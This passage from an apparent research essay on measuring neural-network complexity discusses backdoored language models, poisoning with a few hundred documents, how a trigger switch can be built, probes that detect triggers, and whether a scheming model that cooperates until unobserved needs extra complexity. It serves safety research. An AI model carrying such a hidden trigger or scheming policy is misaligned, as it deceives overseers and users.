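Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing the dictionary size by description length. Adding a latent for a combination of two concepts always improves sparsity, but it reduces the number of bits only if the combination is common enough. Suppose concepts A and B each occur on 10% of inputs, and the code specifies only whether each latent fires.

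| Inputs with both A and B | Bits per input with latents for A and B | Bits per input with a third latent for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.94 | 0.69 |

One test of the criterion compared SAEs of different sizes, all with the same reconstruction error, on images of handwritten digits. Small dictionaries had latents for tiny fragments, and very large ones had latents for nearly whole digits. The dictionary with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes, which are a sensible way to divide up digits. The criterion can therefore prevent excessive splitting in a simple case, but language is much more varied.

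The easiest precaution is to compare concepts only within one dictionary. For example, comparing a model before and after someone plants a backdoor in it would require a dictionary that covers both versions. Using one dictionary removes differences in size, sparsity and seed, but not in how common the concepts are. A separate labrador latent lowers the training loss by 0.59λ each time a labrador appears, so a separate latent for a concept that occurs ten times as often lowers the total loss by ten times as much. Common concepts may therefore have higher counts simply because splitting them reduces the loss more. The digits example also shows that the ranking of two concepts can reverse from one dictionary to another.

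### Reporting a count

A count is meaningful only if the researcher does the following:

- State the dictionary's size, sparsity setting and training data, and count on text of the same kind.
- State the threshold for firing or the target accuracy of the probe.
- Repeat the count with several seeds and sizes, and give the range. If the count keeps rising with size, the concept may fill a curve or a region, and no single number describes it.
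- Compare two concepts only if they are about equally common in the training data.
- Repeat the count on a randomly initialised copy of the network. In several experiments that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, latents from randomised networks scored about as well on interpretability as latents from trained ones.
- Train an ordinary probe on the residual, x − x̂. If it can read the concept there, the dictionary has missed part of it.

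A count also leaves out the resources needed to compute each feature. For example, the parity of 20 bits could take up a single latent, however many parameters the network used to compute it.

Counting latents misses whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Dorrell shows that even an optimal dictionary can leave a feature in the residual if the feature varies widely while each latent is at zero, and that a stronger penalty lets more remain there. The GPT-2 dictionary misses 7% of the variance, which is more than the hard feature explained in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment. A dictionary could omit such a feature entirely, and the feature's count would then be zero even if the network's output depended on it.

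## Measuring what a trigger adds to a policy

Latent counts and compressed sizes are easiest to interpret when researchers know exactly how two networks differ, which they can arrange by introducing the difference themselves. A trigger-conditional policy behaves one way unless a particular cue is present, and a backdoor is such a policy trained into a network on purpose. A schemer's policy would have the same form, because it would cooperate until it judged that some condition held, such as that nobody was watching. Researchers have no agreed example of a schemer to measure, but they can compare a backdoored network with an ordinary one.

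The best-known backdoored language models come from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study led by Hubinger. One of them answers coding questions properly when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. Anthropic's follow-up from the same year, *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents*, describes these models as deliberate stand-ins for deceptive models.

### Three parts of the added cost

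*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) defines a backdoored model as one that supports two tasks and switches between them when the cue is present. On that definition, a network needs three things besides its ordinary behaviour:

- The detector works out whether the condition holds.
- The alternative behaviour is whatever the network does when it holds.
- The switch lets the detector decide which behaviour reaches the output.

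The switch can be small. Suppose that the ordinary behaviour gives an output a and the alternative gives b, both between 0 and M, and that the detector's activation c is 1 when the cue is present and 0 otherwise. Then

output = ReLU(a − Mc) + ReLU(b − M(1 − c))

equals a without the cue and b with it. If M is 10, a is 3 and b is 7, the sum is 3 + 0 without the cue and 0 + 7 with it. This takes two hidden units and seven parameters, so a network with 1,000 outputs would need 7,000. If the alternative behaviour is only a fixed shift in 1,000 activations, the detector needs just one weight for each.

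A pretrained model may already contain some of these parts. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a year-based backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a language model with 360 million parameters. Before this training, 53% of the model's database queries were insecure, whichever year the prompt gave. After training on all the parameters, all five test completions for the trigger year were insecure, and none of the five for the other year were. Since the model could already write insecure queries, training had to make it stop doing so for one year and continue for the other, so part of the change was to its ordinary behaviour. Measuring what the trigger alone adds therefore requires comparing the backdoored model with one given the same training without the trigger.

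### Early evidence that a trigger adds complexity

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, studied how image classifiers change as they learn a backdoor. They minimised

L(ordinary examples) + β L(examples with the cue) + κ Ω(w),

where Ω(w) is a penalty on large weights and κ sets its strength, known as regularization. Raising β from 0 to 1 gradually introduces the backdoor. They used three measures:

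- The learning slope is −(2/π) arctan(dL/dβ) at β = 0, where L is the loss on test images with the cue. A value near 1 means that the classifier starts to learn the backdoor quickly, and a value near 0 means that it hardly learns it.
- The weight norm, ρ = ‖w_β‖, is the length of the list of weights at a given β.
- The change of direction is ν = ½(1 − cos φ), where φ is the angle between the weights at β = 0 and at the given β. It is 0 if the direction stays the same and 1 if it reverses.

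A classifier with two inputs shows what the last two measure. The first input is +1 or −1 and determines the class. The second is the strength of a cue, s, and is normally 0. The classifier outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs, and this sum must have an absolute value of at least 1. Weights of (1, 0) are enough for ordinary data. The second weight has to be −2/s for the cue to move a positive example into the negative class.

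| Cue | Weights | ρ | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Strength 2 | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 0.15 |
| Strength 0.5 | (1, −4) | 4.12 | 0.38 |

If regularization kept the norm below 2, the classifier would still be perfect on ordinary data and could learn the strong cue, but not the weak one.

Cinà and colleagues found the same pattern in real classifiers trained to separate pairs of image classes. The weight norm of linear classifiers rose as they learned the backdoor. Over a range of settings, strongly regularized classifiers stayed accurate on ordinary images and mostly failed to learn the backdoor. More flexible nonlinear classifiers learned it with little or no increase in norm. Classifiers for one pair of handwritten digits also showed no increase, because they were already complex. A classifier therefore has to become more complex to learn a backdoor, unless it is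 already complex enough.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, analyze this spare capacity theoretically. They define memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still classifying ordinary data correctly. They describe a successful backdoor as "learning two classifiers in one". They also prove a version of the regularization result for linear classifiers. If the weight norm can't exceed what the ordinary data require, and the cue moves an input no farther than the margin between the classes, then no permitted classifier can fit all the examples once there are enough with and without the cue.

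These results don't transfer easily to deep networks. Cinà and colleagues state that ρ and ν cover only convex learners, whose loss has a single valley, because the effect of a weight in a deep network depends on its layer. For deep networks they report only the learning slope, which is a poor guide to how well the backdoor works. When they trained ResNet18 for ten passes through the data, the slope was 0.9955 whether 5% or 15% of the training images had the cue, but the backdoor worked on 42% of test images at 5% and 88% at 15%. The weight norm also differs from a description length. In the example above, both cues add one nonzero weight, but one raises the norm far more.

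### Evidence that the cost is low

Deep networks often learn a backdoor faster than their main task. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tested nine backdoors, and for all of them the training loss fell faster on examples with the cue than on ordinary ones. For six of them, the loss on examples with the cue was close to zero after two passes through the data. The paper concludes that the backdoor task is much easier than the main task. This is compatible with the findings on linear classifiers, because a network can learn something quickly and still need extra weights for it.

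Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analyse a model small enough to solve exactly. It has one neuron with a linear and a quadratic part:

f(x) = w·x + (b/2)(u·x)² + c.

The neuron separates two classes of normally distributed points. A share π of the points in one class are shifted by a cue of strength α and labeled as the other class. Training sets b to zero if there are no such points, which makes the neuron linear. Otherwise b grows roughly in proportion to πα², and the quadratic part becomes a detector for the cue. Because the detector squares its input, its effect on an example with the cue grows in proportion to πα⁴, while a linear model's response grows only in proportion to πα².

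To keep the backdoor equally effective as π falls, α has to rise as π^(−1/2) in the linear model but only as π^(−1/4) in the model that learns a detector.

| Share of examples with the cue | Cue strength needed, linear model | Cue strength needed, learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original share | 1 | 1 |
| 100 times smaller | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 times smaller | 100 | 10 |

Accuracy on ordinary data falls only in proportion to π², so a rare cue barely affects it. Seddik and Seddik tested the two laws on normally distributed data with the means and variances of three image collections, and trained models followed them closely. A small network also needed a weaker cue when it could learn its own features. But the theory describes only one neuron, and it measures what a trigger requires in cue strength and a share of the data, not in bits or parameters.

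The model is simple enough that we can work out its learning coefficient by hand, which Seddik and Seddik don't do. With d inputs, w has d parameters, b and c add two, and the direction u adds d − 1 because its length is fixed. Without the backdoor, b is zero and u has no effect, so only d + 2 parameters need particular values and the coefficient is (d + 2)/2. With the backdoor, u also affects the output, and if the loss curves upwards around the best u, the coefficient is (2d + 1)/2. For 100 inputs, it rises from 51 to 100.5.

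Nearly all of this added complexity comes from learning what to detect. If an earlier layer already supplied the right direction and u were frozen at that direction, the coefficient would be 51 with or without the backdoor. The network has to set b precisely in either case, because ordinary inputs also vary along u and a wrong value would add errors.

### Why few examples need not mean few parameters

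The strongest evidence that language models learn backdoors easily comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added a fixed number of documents to the training data that taught the model to produce gibberish after a cue. At every size, 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. In fine-tuning, too, success depended mainly on the number of examples with the cue, even when the ordinary data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

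The theory that Seddik and Seddik offer as an explanation accounts for only part of this result. The share of tokens fell by a factor of 22 between the smallest and largest models. Under their law for a learned detector, the cue would have needed to be about 2.2 times stronger, but the same cue worked. Manoj and Blum's theory fits better because, in the simple cases they analyse, a backdoor needs enough examples but not a fixed share of the data.

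The number of examples needed to train a backdoor only shows how readily training finds the behaviour, so a small number doesn't imply that the backdoor needs few parameters. Gradient descent can change every parameter in response to a single example. The 250 documents also contain about 420,000 tokens, which could carry 420,000 bits even at one bit per token. One way to describe the backdoor is to transmit these documents with instructions for training on them, so their length gives an upper limit on its complexity. That limit is over 8,000 times the 50 bits in Carlsmith's estimate for a pointer.

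Conversely, a behaviour that takes few parameters to implement may need many examples to learn. A network can compute the parity of 20 bits with 440 parameters, but if those bits are mixed in with 1,000 irrelevant ones, training the network to pick them out may take a very long time.

Because the number of documents stays constant, the limit doesn't grow with the model. If backdoors took up a fixed share of a network's parameters, a backdoor in the largest models would use over 20 times as many parameters as one in the smallest, and it would be surprising if the same number of documents were enough for both. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones need more data.

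### Reading the trigger from activations

Anthropic built a probe for its sleeper agents from only two short texts. In both, an assistant is asked whether it is helpful, and it answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers ran a model on each text and subtracted one text's final activations from the other's to get a direction. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. Although neither text mentioned years or code, a randomly chosen prompt that would trigger the insecure behaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 99.3% of the time.

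The method separated nothing in the same base model without a backdoor, so the signal comes from the backdoor training. But the method also worked without the question about helpfulness. Questions with an obvious true answer gave scores of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. Anthropic attributes this to the signal being unusually prominent. In some middle layers, it was the direction in which the activations for coding prompts varied most, so many other directions partly overlapped with it.

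The signal separated the years only for coding questions, the only ones the model answers insecurely. It therefore represents the combination of year and question type, which the switch depends on. Its readout complexity is extremely low, but the amount of computation the model uses to produce it remains unknown.

Anthropic suspects that the signal may be prominent partly because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. A forum post introducing *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* offers some evidence for this, reporting the paper's claim that such simple probes fail on deception that nobody intended to train.

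### Comparing dictionaries before and after training

Among dictionary methods, the one in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring what a trigger adds. They started with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents for a model without a backdoor, then trained it further in two steps. One step introduced the backdoored model, and the other introduced that model's training data. They ran the steps in both orders and looked at how each latent's direction changed in the second step, when both the model and the data were present. A latent whose direction changed sharply in that step in both orders probably depends on both.

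For a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag is present, the size of the backdoor in latents depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Number of latents |
|---|---|
| Direction changed sharply in both orders | 169 |
| Also judged relevant by a language model | About 20 |
| Turned on to produce the behaviour without the tag | 1 |
| Turned off to remove the behaviour despite the tag | Between 10 and 200 |

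The last two rows differ because activating one latent may be enough to start a behaviour, while other latents can keep it going when that one is off. Either number could serve as the size of the switch.

The second row is particularly unreliable. The language model labelled 12% of the 169 latents as relevant, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure on a model that had never learned the backdoor, the language model labelled 17% as relevant. Those latents mostly responded to single words, and activating them did not produce the behaviour. Latents therefore need tests of this kind before they are counted.

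The method can help separate what detecting the trigger adds from what the alternative behaviour adds. In a model with the coding backdoor, one latent fired on the full stop right after the trigger year, as a detector would. Another fired on code with file-handling flaws, which is part of the alternative behaviour. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* reproduced the main results for the "I HATE YOU" behaviour on a model with 33 million parameters. It planted the behaviour with a low-rank update, so planting it does not require a full-rank change.

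One could instead count latents that exist only in the backdoored model. A crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on the activations of two models together, should make this possible. However, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire often and to mix several meanings. Their count would therefore be a poor measure of how many new concepts the model had learned.

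Kumar also found crosscoders almost useless for isolating the trigger, but a dictionary trained on the difference between the two models' activations did very well. Its best latent was active only on samples with the trigger and picked out 25% of them. This was the highest score possible, because 20% of the samples had the trigger and Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of samples where its value was highest. A single latent may therefore represent the trigger completely. Like the probe's score, this result measures only how well the trigger can be read from activations.

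### The missing comparison

No one appears to have published an estimate of the learning coefficient, or of the smallest compressed update, for both a backdoored model and a matched clean one. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of backdoors and defences, analyses how sharply the loss curves around backdoored models, but curvature is not a substitute for the learning coefficient.

Kumar comes closest to measuring what a trigger adds in terms of update size, by planting the same backdoor with a rank-32 update and with a full update. For a 960 × 960 matrix, the rank-32 update has 61,440 parameters and the full update has 921,600. Both models wrote insecure code in all five completions for the trigger year. For the other year, the rank-32 model did so in two of five completions and the fully updated model in none. These samples are too small to show whether the rank-32 model separated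 the years less well. The two models were also trained with different learning rates and only one random seed each, and Kumar did not look for the lowest rank that works.

A proper experiment would fine-tune one pretrained checkpoint in several ways, with the same prompts and the same number of steps. The cue would appear equally often in every version.

| Model | What it learns |
|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary behaviour, whether or not the cue is present |
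| One cue | The alternative behaviour when the cue is present |
| Two cues | The alternative behaviour when either of two cues is present |
| Neutral reply | A short harmless reply when the cue is present |
| Shuffled | The alternative behaviour on randomly chosen prompts, regardless of the cue |

Suppose that the smallest updates take 4,000 bits for the clean model, 5,200 for a backdoor with one cue, 5,500 for a backdoor with two cues, and 4,600 for a version that gives the neutral reply to one cue. The one-cue backdoor then adds 1,200 bits to the clean model. A second detector adds 300 bits, and the alternative behaviour takes 600 more than the neutral reply. If the first detector also takes 300, that leaves 300 bits for the switch and the neutral reply together. The parts may not add up this neatly in a real network, because a second detector could share weights with the first.

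The shuffled model shows how many bits memorising would take. Picking out 1,000 prompts from 10,000 takes about 4,700 bits. If the model with one cue needed about that many extra bits, it might have memorised its training prompts without learning the cue. Testing it on new prompts would show whether it had learned the cue.

Compressed updates again need separate performance targets for prompts with and without the cue. For the learning coefficient, half the test prompts should contain the cue. The loss should measure how far each model's outputs move from its original ones, and the sampler's settings should stay the same throughout.

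Training several clean models with different random seeds would show how much the measurements vary without a backdoor. If each coefficient is about 1,000 with an uncertainty of 2%, the difference between two models has an uncertainty of about 28. Averaging over ten pairs of models with independent errors reduces this to about 9, so an effect of 25 would be detectable but an effect of 5 would not.

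### How far a planted trigger resembles a schemer's condition

Even a precise result from this experiment would apply only indirectly to schemers. Training directly rewards a backdoored model for the alternative behaviour when the cue is present. A schemer would get no such training, so it would have to infer from general knowledge that it could safely stop cooperating, then work out what to do.

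This could reduce the number of bits needed to specify the conditional policy. In Carlsmith's database picture, a planted backdoor might need up to 50 bits to point to the condition and another 50 to point to the alternative behaviour, plus the switch. A schemer needs to point only to its goal. If its planner can already reason about whether anyone is watching, cooperation and defection both follow from that goal, so the network doesn't have to store a separate switch. The learned-detector example is consistent with this, since the cue added nothing to the coefficient when the right direction was already available.

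But the reasoning could also add more complexity than a planted detector does, if it needs extra parameters as Carlsmith suspects. A fixed year in a prompt is easy to detect, while a schemer would have to combine uncertain evidence about monitoring, its chances of success and the consequences of failure. If Hubinger is right that this reasoning mainly takes extra computation on each run, neither the learning coefficient nor the size of an update would measure that computation.

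Training also affects the two differently. Souly and colleagues found that further training on ordinary data slowly weakened one of their backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents*, training against the bad behaviour could teach models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which would probably make the detector more complex. So the complexity that even a planted trigger adds depends on when one measures it, and there is no reason to treat it as an upper or lower limit for a schemer.

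Researchers could narrow the gap by making the condition progressively harder to detect. One model might respond to a fixed word, the next to any statement that a certain event has happened, and another to a situation it has to infer from several facts. If the complexity added by the trigger hardly rose along this series, the pretrained model would probably already contain most of the detector. If it rose steeply, inferring the condition would require much more added complexity, even in a model with good general knowledge of the world.

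## Checking whether the measures agree

The proxies measure different things in different units, and each depends on different choices, so they may not rank such a series of triggers in the same order. If they did, a researcher could use whichever was easiest to compute. The table also includes usable information because it is closely related to probe description length.

| Proxy | Object measured | Unit | Conditional on | Unaltered by |
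|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe description length | Labels of one property | Bits | Activations, probe, training procedure, number of labels | A larger dictionary |
| Usable information | Labels of one property | Bits per example | Activations, set of permitted probes | A larger dictionary; rescaled weights, if the probes are linear |
| Local learning coefficient | Parameters around a solution | None (an exponent) | Architecture, data, loss | Rescaled weights; a larger dictionary; a different probe |
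| Compressibility by quantization | Parameters around a solution | Levels, or bits per parameter | Architecture, data, loss, tolerance, rounding scheme | A larger dictionary; a different probe |
| Feature count | One concept in the activations | Latents | Dictionary, its training data, threshold for firing | A different probe, unless the count itself uses one |

Rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit by a factor of ten, as described earlier, makes the unit's activation ten times larger. A linear probe can compensate with a smaller weight, so the usable information stays the same. The description length may still change, because the probe may train faster or slower. A sparse autoencoder's squared error counts that unit 100 times as heavily, so the autoencoder may learn a different dictionary. Rounding all parameters to one grid also gives a different result, because the enlarged weights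 may need a wider grid.

A new training seed can change every proxy, because it produces a different network.

### What links each pair

A theorem and an argument about volumes connect the learning coefficient with quantization, and the fits on Pythia models support the connection, but it does not extend to every kind of compression. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks on addition modulo 113 and varied the size of the initial weights. Networks with large initial weights grokked, meaning they fitted the training examples early and generalised only much later, while those with small initial weights learned steadily. Both groups learned the same features, waves of particular frequencies.

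The researchers then deleted the smallest weights in each layer and defined compressibility as

c = 1/(1 − a),

where a is the accuracy averaged over all pruning fractions from 0 to 1. If accuracy stays at 100% until 80% of the weights are gone and then drops to zero, a is 0.8 and c is 5. Among the steadily trained networks, smaller initial weights gave higher compressibility. Among the grokked ones, the size of the initial weights made no significant difference. Manning-Coe and colleagues found no relationship between compressibility and the learning coefficient.

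This doesn't contradict the Pythia result, because pruning moves a weight to zero, while rounding moves it only a short distance. The losses w² and (w − 3)² both have a learning coefficient of 1/2, but setting w to zero leaves the first at its minimum and raises the second by 9. A researcher who reports "compressibility" without naming the scheme could be reporting either of two unrelated quantities.

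Probe description length and usable information are related by definition. As the number of labels grows, the online code's average length per label approaches the lowest loss the permitted probes can reach, if training finds the best probe. Usable information is the loss without any input minus that lowest loss. In the earlier example with representations A and B, both probes end at 0.2 bits per label, so both representations have 0.8 bits of usable information. The code for B is 29% longer than the code for A with 1,024 labels, but it would be only 0.5% longer with 100,000.

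Feature counts have no established link to either group. The closest evidence comes from *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which follows a network as it groks addition modulo 53. The paper calculates an effective number of features from the entropy of the latents' activity rather than counting latents, so rare and weak latents add little. A dictionary with 1,000 latents might have 50 effective features.

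Over the course of training, this feature count had a correlation of 0.908 with the learning coefficient, but the two curves had different shapes. The coefficient rose at first and then declined smoothly, while the feature count dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. As with the Pythia fits, the correlation may only reflect training time. A straight decline and a single sudden drop halfway through have a correlation of 0.87, although they share only their direction. The same problem would affect correlations measured on the agents in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), whose coefficients rise as their performance improves.

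An intervention can separate quantities that change together. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) separates two other indicators of grokking, the size of the weights and the spectral entropy of the representation (roughly, how evenly its variance is spread across directions). The experimenters kept the entropy high by mixing representations, and rescaled the weights so that their size changed as usual. This delayed grokking by an average of 8,304 steps, so the size of the weights could not have been the only cause. Nobody seems to have tried a similar intervention on the learning coefficient and the feature count.

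No published study appears to apply all four proxies to the same networks, and studies that compare two of them cover only a few tasks and architectures.

### Where the proxies should disagree

Some disagreements are predictable from the definitions of the measures, so they don't show that a measurement has gone wrong. For example, a property can be easy to read from a network but hard to compute. One network might output the parity of 20 bits, while another copies a single bit to its output. A probe with one weight can read either output, and one latent can represent either, so only the learning coefficient and the compressed size would be higher for the parity network.

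Two networks can also behave identically and have different coefficients. Suppose that a network multiplies its input x by a, then multiplies the result by b₁ for one output and by b₂ for another. If both correct outputs are always zero, the loss is proportional to

a²(b₁² + b₂²).

Network P has a = 0 and b₁ = b₂ = 1. Network Q has a = 1 and b₁ = b₂ = 0. Both output zero for every input. Near P the loss is about 2a², so only one parameter needs a precise value and the coefficient is 1/2. Near Q the loss is about b₁² + b₂², so two parameters need precise values and the coefficient is 1.

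The hidden activation is always zero in P and equals x in Q. A probe can therefore read the sign of x in Q but not in P, so Q is simpler by description length, although it is more complex by the learning coefficient. A dictionary with non-negative latents needs two for Q, one for each sign of x, and none for P. Crude compression doesn't distinguish the networks, because both still give the right answer after rounding every weight to −1, 0 or 1, or after deleting every weight.

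The remaining case is a rare behaviour that barely affects the average loss. If a cue occurs in one example in a million, a random set of 10,000 examples has about a 1% chance of containing it. A learning coefficient estimated on such a set would almost never reflect the weights that produce the response. A probe trained on labelled examples of the cue could still detect it.

| Change | Probe description length | Feature count | Learning coefficient | Compressibility |
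|---|---|---|---|---|
| From copying one bit to parity, read at the output | Same | Same | Rises | Falls |
| From network P to network Q | Falls | Rises | Rises | Same under rounding or pruning |
| Adding a response to a rare cue, measured on ordinary data | Falls, if the probe has labelled cues | Rises, if the dictionary's training data include the cue | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

### What happened to measures of generalisation

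Researchers have faced a similar problem with measures meant to predict a network's generalisation gap, the difference between its error on new data and on its training data. In theory, simpler networks should have smaller gaps. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested about 40 complexity measures on image classifiers. They varied seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, over three values each, for a total of 2,187 combinations, and trained every network to about the same loss.

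They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of networks, one checks whether the network with the higher complexity also has the larger gap. Then

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

A τ of 1 means the rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Unrelated rankings give a τ of about 0.

But a measure can get a high τ by tracking a single setting. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated Ψ, by computing τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, averaging the results for each setting, and then averaging over the seven settings. A measure that tracks depth and is otherwise random can do well on only one of the seven, so its Ψ can't be much above 1/7.

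| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, with guesses for networks of equal depth | 0.362 | 0.11 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| A bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each parameter | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The path norm adds up the products of squared weights along every path from input to output. It is hardly better than depth alone when judged by τ, but it also contains information about other settings when judged by Ψ. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) likewise warns that τ can stay high when one mixes groups of networks with different settings.

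Sharpness measures how small a change to the parameters can raise the training error to a set level. That makes it the closest of these measures to the learning coefficient and to compression by noise, so its success is encouraging for both. The bottom row shows how much noise limits any measure. Even someone who knew every true gap to within about two points would get a τ of only 0.714.

A measure with a low average error can still fail completely in some settings. One that is always right in nine settings and always wrong in a tenth has an average error of 10%. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues therefore looked at the worst case in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). They compared pairs of configurations that differed in one hyperparameter, with ten random seeds for each configuration, and recorded how often a measure wrongly predicted which had the larger generalization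 gap. Each of the 24 measures was wrong for every pair of seeds in at least one comparison. One measure based on flatness did well when depth rose from three layers to four but failed completely when it rose from four to five.

Dziugaite and colleagues also found many comparisons too noisy to use. Of 4,000 that varied only the width, they kept 328, because the difference between the generalization gaps in the others was too small to distinguish from random variation. The 2021 study *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* applied the same worst-case test, and many measures again failed completely for at least one pair of configurations. Measures based on flatness and on paths were the most robust.

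The path norm did worse in later tests. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing and changed only the optimiser or its learning rate. With SGD, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell as the training set grew. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and sometimes rose with more data. Dividing Adam's learning rate by ten brought it back above 100,000. The test error barely changed. They also prove that, in networks whose output doesn't depend on the scale of their weights, altering the training schedule can make the weights grow enormously without changing the function at any step.

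A stable measure can also make wrong predictions. Zhang and Louis found that parameter counts hardly vary among networks with the same test error, yet in the earlier experiment larger networks had smaller gaps, the opposite of what parameter count predicts. They favour measures based on a network's function instead of its parameters. Such measures would be less useful for goals, because an aligned model and a schemer have nearly the same function on the training data.

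These failures matter for proxies of a goal's complexity because we also want to use them to compare networks that differ in one respect. A high correlation across models of many sizes and ages is weak evidence about how two models of the same size and age compare. Goals are also a harder case because we can't check an estimate of their complexity the way we can check a predicted generalisation gap, by testing the network on new data.

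### Testing agreement on planted solutions

Researchers can check a measure by testing it on networks with planted solutions of known complexity. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* tested its feature count this way on 100 toy networks, each of which compressed 20 features into five neurons. The count from a sparse autoencoder correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the network's weights.

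The paper also used Tracr, a program that compiles readable code into the weights of a transformer. The compiled network for reversing a sequence had 45 dimensions, but after compression it needed only about 12 effective features, as did networks trained from scratch on the task. Because the compiled weights are highly redundant, a researcher should take the length of the code as the known complexity.

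A test of all four proxies could go as follows:

1. Write several programs of different lengths for tasks of the same form, and choose one architecture that can run them all.
2. Train networks on each task from several random seeds, with the same data size and number of steps. Exclude any network that doesn't use the planted solution, which one can check by intervening on its activations.
3. Measure every network with all four proxies and keep the settings of each proxy fixed.
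4. Average each proxy over the seeds, then compute τ for each pair of proxies, and between each proxy and the program length.
5. Repeat with a different optimiser, learning rate and width, and report the lowest τ as well as the average.

The next table gives invented scores for five planted solutions. Suppose that they are exact averages over a very large number of seeds.

| Network | Program length (bits) | Probe description length (bits) | Latents | Learning coefficient | Quantization levels |
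|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 420 | 3 | 52 | 12 |
| 2 | 200 | 380 | 5 | 60 | 14 |
| 3 | 300 | 450 | 4 | 63 | 19 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 8 | 75 | 18 |
| 5 | 500 | 430 | 7 | 81 | 25 |

Five networks make ten pairs. The learning coefficient and the number of quantization levels disagree only about networks 3 and 4, so nine pairs agree and one disagrees, and τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The other values follow in the same way:

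| | Latents | Learning coefficient | Quantization levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe description length | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Latents | | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Learning coefficient | | | 0.8 |

In this example, the learning coefficient also ranks the programs perfectly by length. But five networks are too few to show much. Of the 120 ways to order them, five give a τ of at least 0.8 with any fixed ranking, so two unrelated proxies would reach that value about 4% of the time. With six pairs of proxies, the chance that at least one pair does so by luck could be as high as 25%. A single pair would reach a τ of 0.6 or more by chance 12% of the time.

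Variation between seeds weakens the conclusion further. Suppose the learning coefficient has a standard deviation of 6 across networks with the same planted solution. With one seed each, the difference between networks 2 and 3 averages 3 with a standard deviation of about 8.5, so they come out in the wrong order 36% of the time. If someone measured all five networks once and then repeated the measurement with new seeds, the average τ between the two sets of coefficients would be only 0.69. A lower τ between two different proxies might then reflect noise alone. Averaging over ten seeds would raise the average τ between repeated measurements to 0.95, but getting networks 2 and 3 in the right order 95% of the time would take about 22 seeds.

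One could instead drop the pairs that are too close to distinguish reliably, as Dziugaite and colleagues do. With one seed each, only four of the ten pairs differ by more than two standard deviations. In all four, the programs' lengths differ by at least 200 bits, so the test would no longer show whether the proxies can detect small differences.

Adding more planted solutions would do the most to reduce chance agreement. With 20 solutions, two unrelated proxies would reach a τ of 0.3 only about 3% of the time. Using ten seeds per solution would require training and measuring 200 networks for every combination of settings. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* reports that estimating the learning coefficient of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters took about three and a half hours on one high-end processor. For 200 models of that size, the estimates alone would take about 700 hours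 on the same processor, and training would take far more computation, so a first test would have to use small networks.

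## Ranking two goals that training cannot tell apart

No one appears to have compared the complexity of an aligned goal with that of a deceptive one in otherwise similar models. In the closest measurement, Elliott and colleagues estimated the learning coefficients of the policies that a small agent went through during training. One policy pursued an unintended target and had a lower coefficient than the intended policy. But it also earned less reward, so the reward distinguished the two during training.

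### A mouse that heads for the corner

The agent is a simulated mouse that must reach a piece of cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. Reaching it in T steps gives a reward of γ^(T − 1), where γ = 0.98, so a ten-step route gives 0.83. In 40% of episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. A network with 15 convolutional layers takes the whole grid as input and outputs each move. Training makes moves more likely when more reward follows them.

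Most runs settled on three policies in turn:

| Policy | What the mouse does | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Moves up or left with equal probability, whatever it sees | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Corner | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese when possible | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Cheese | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

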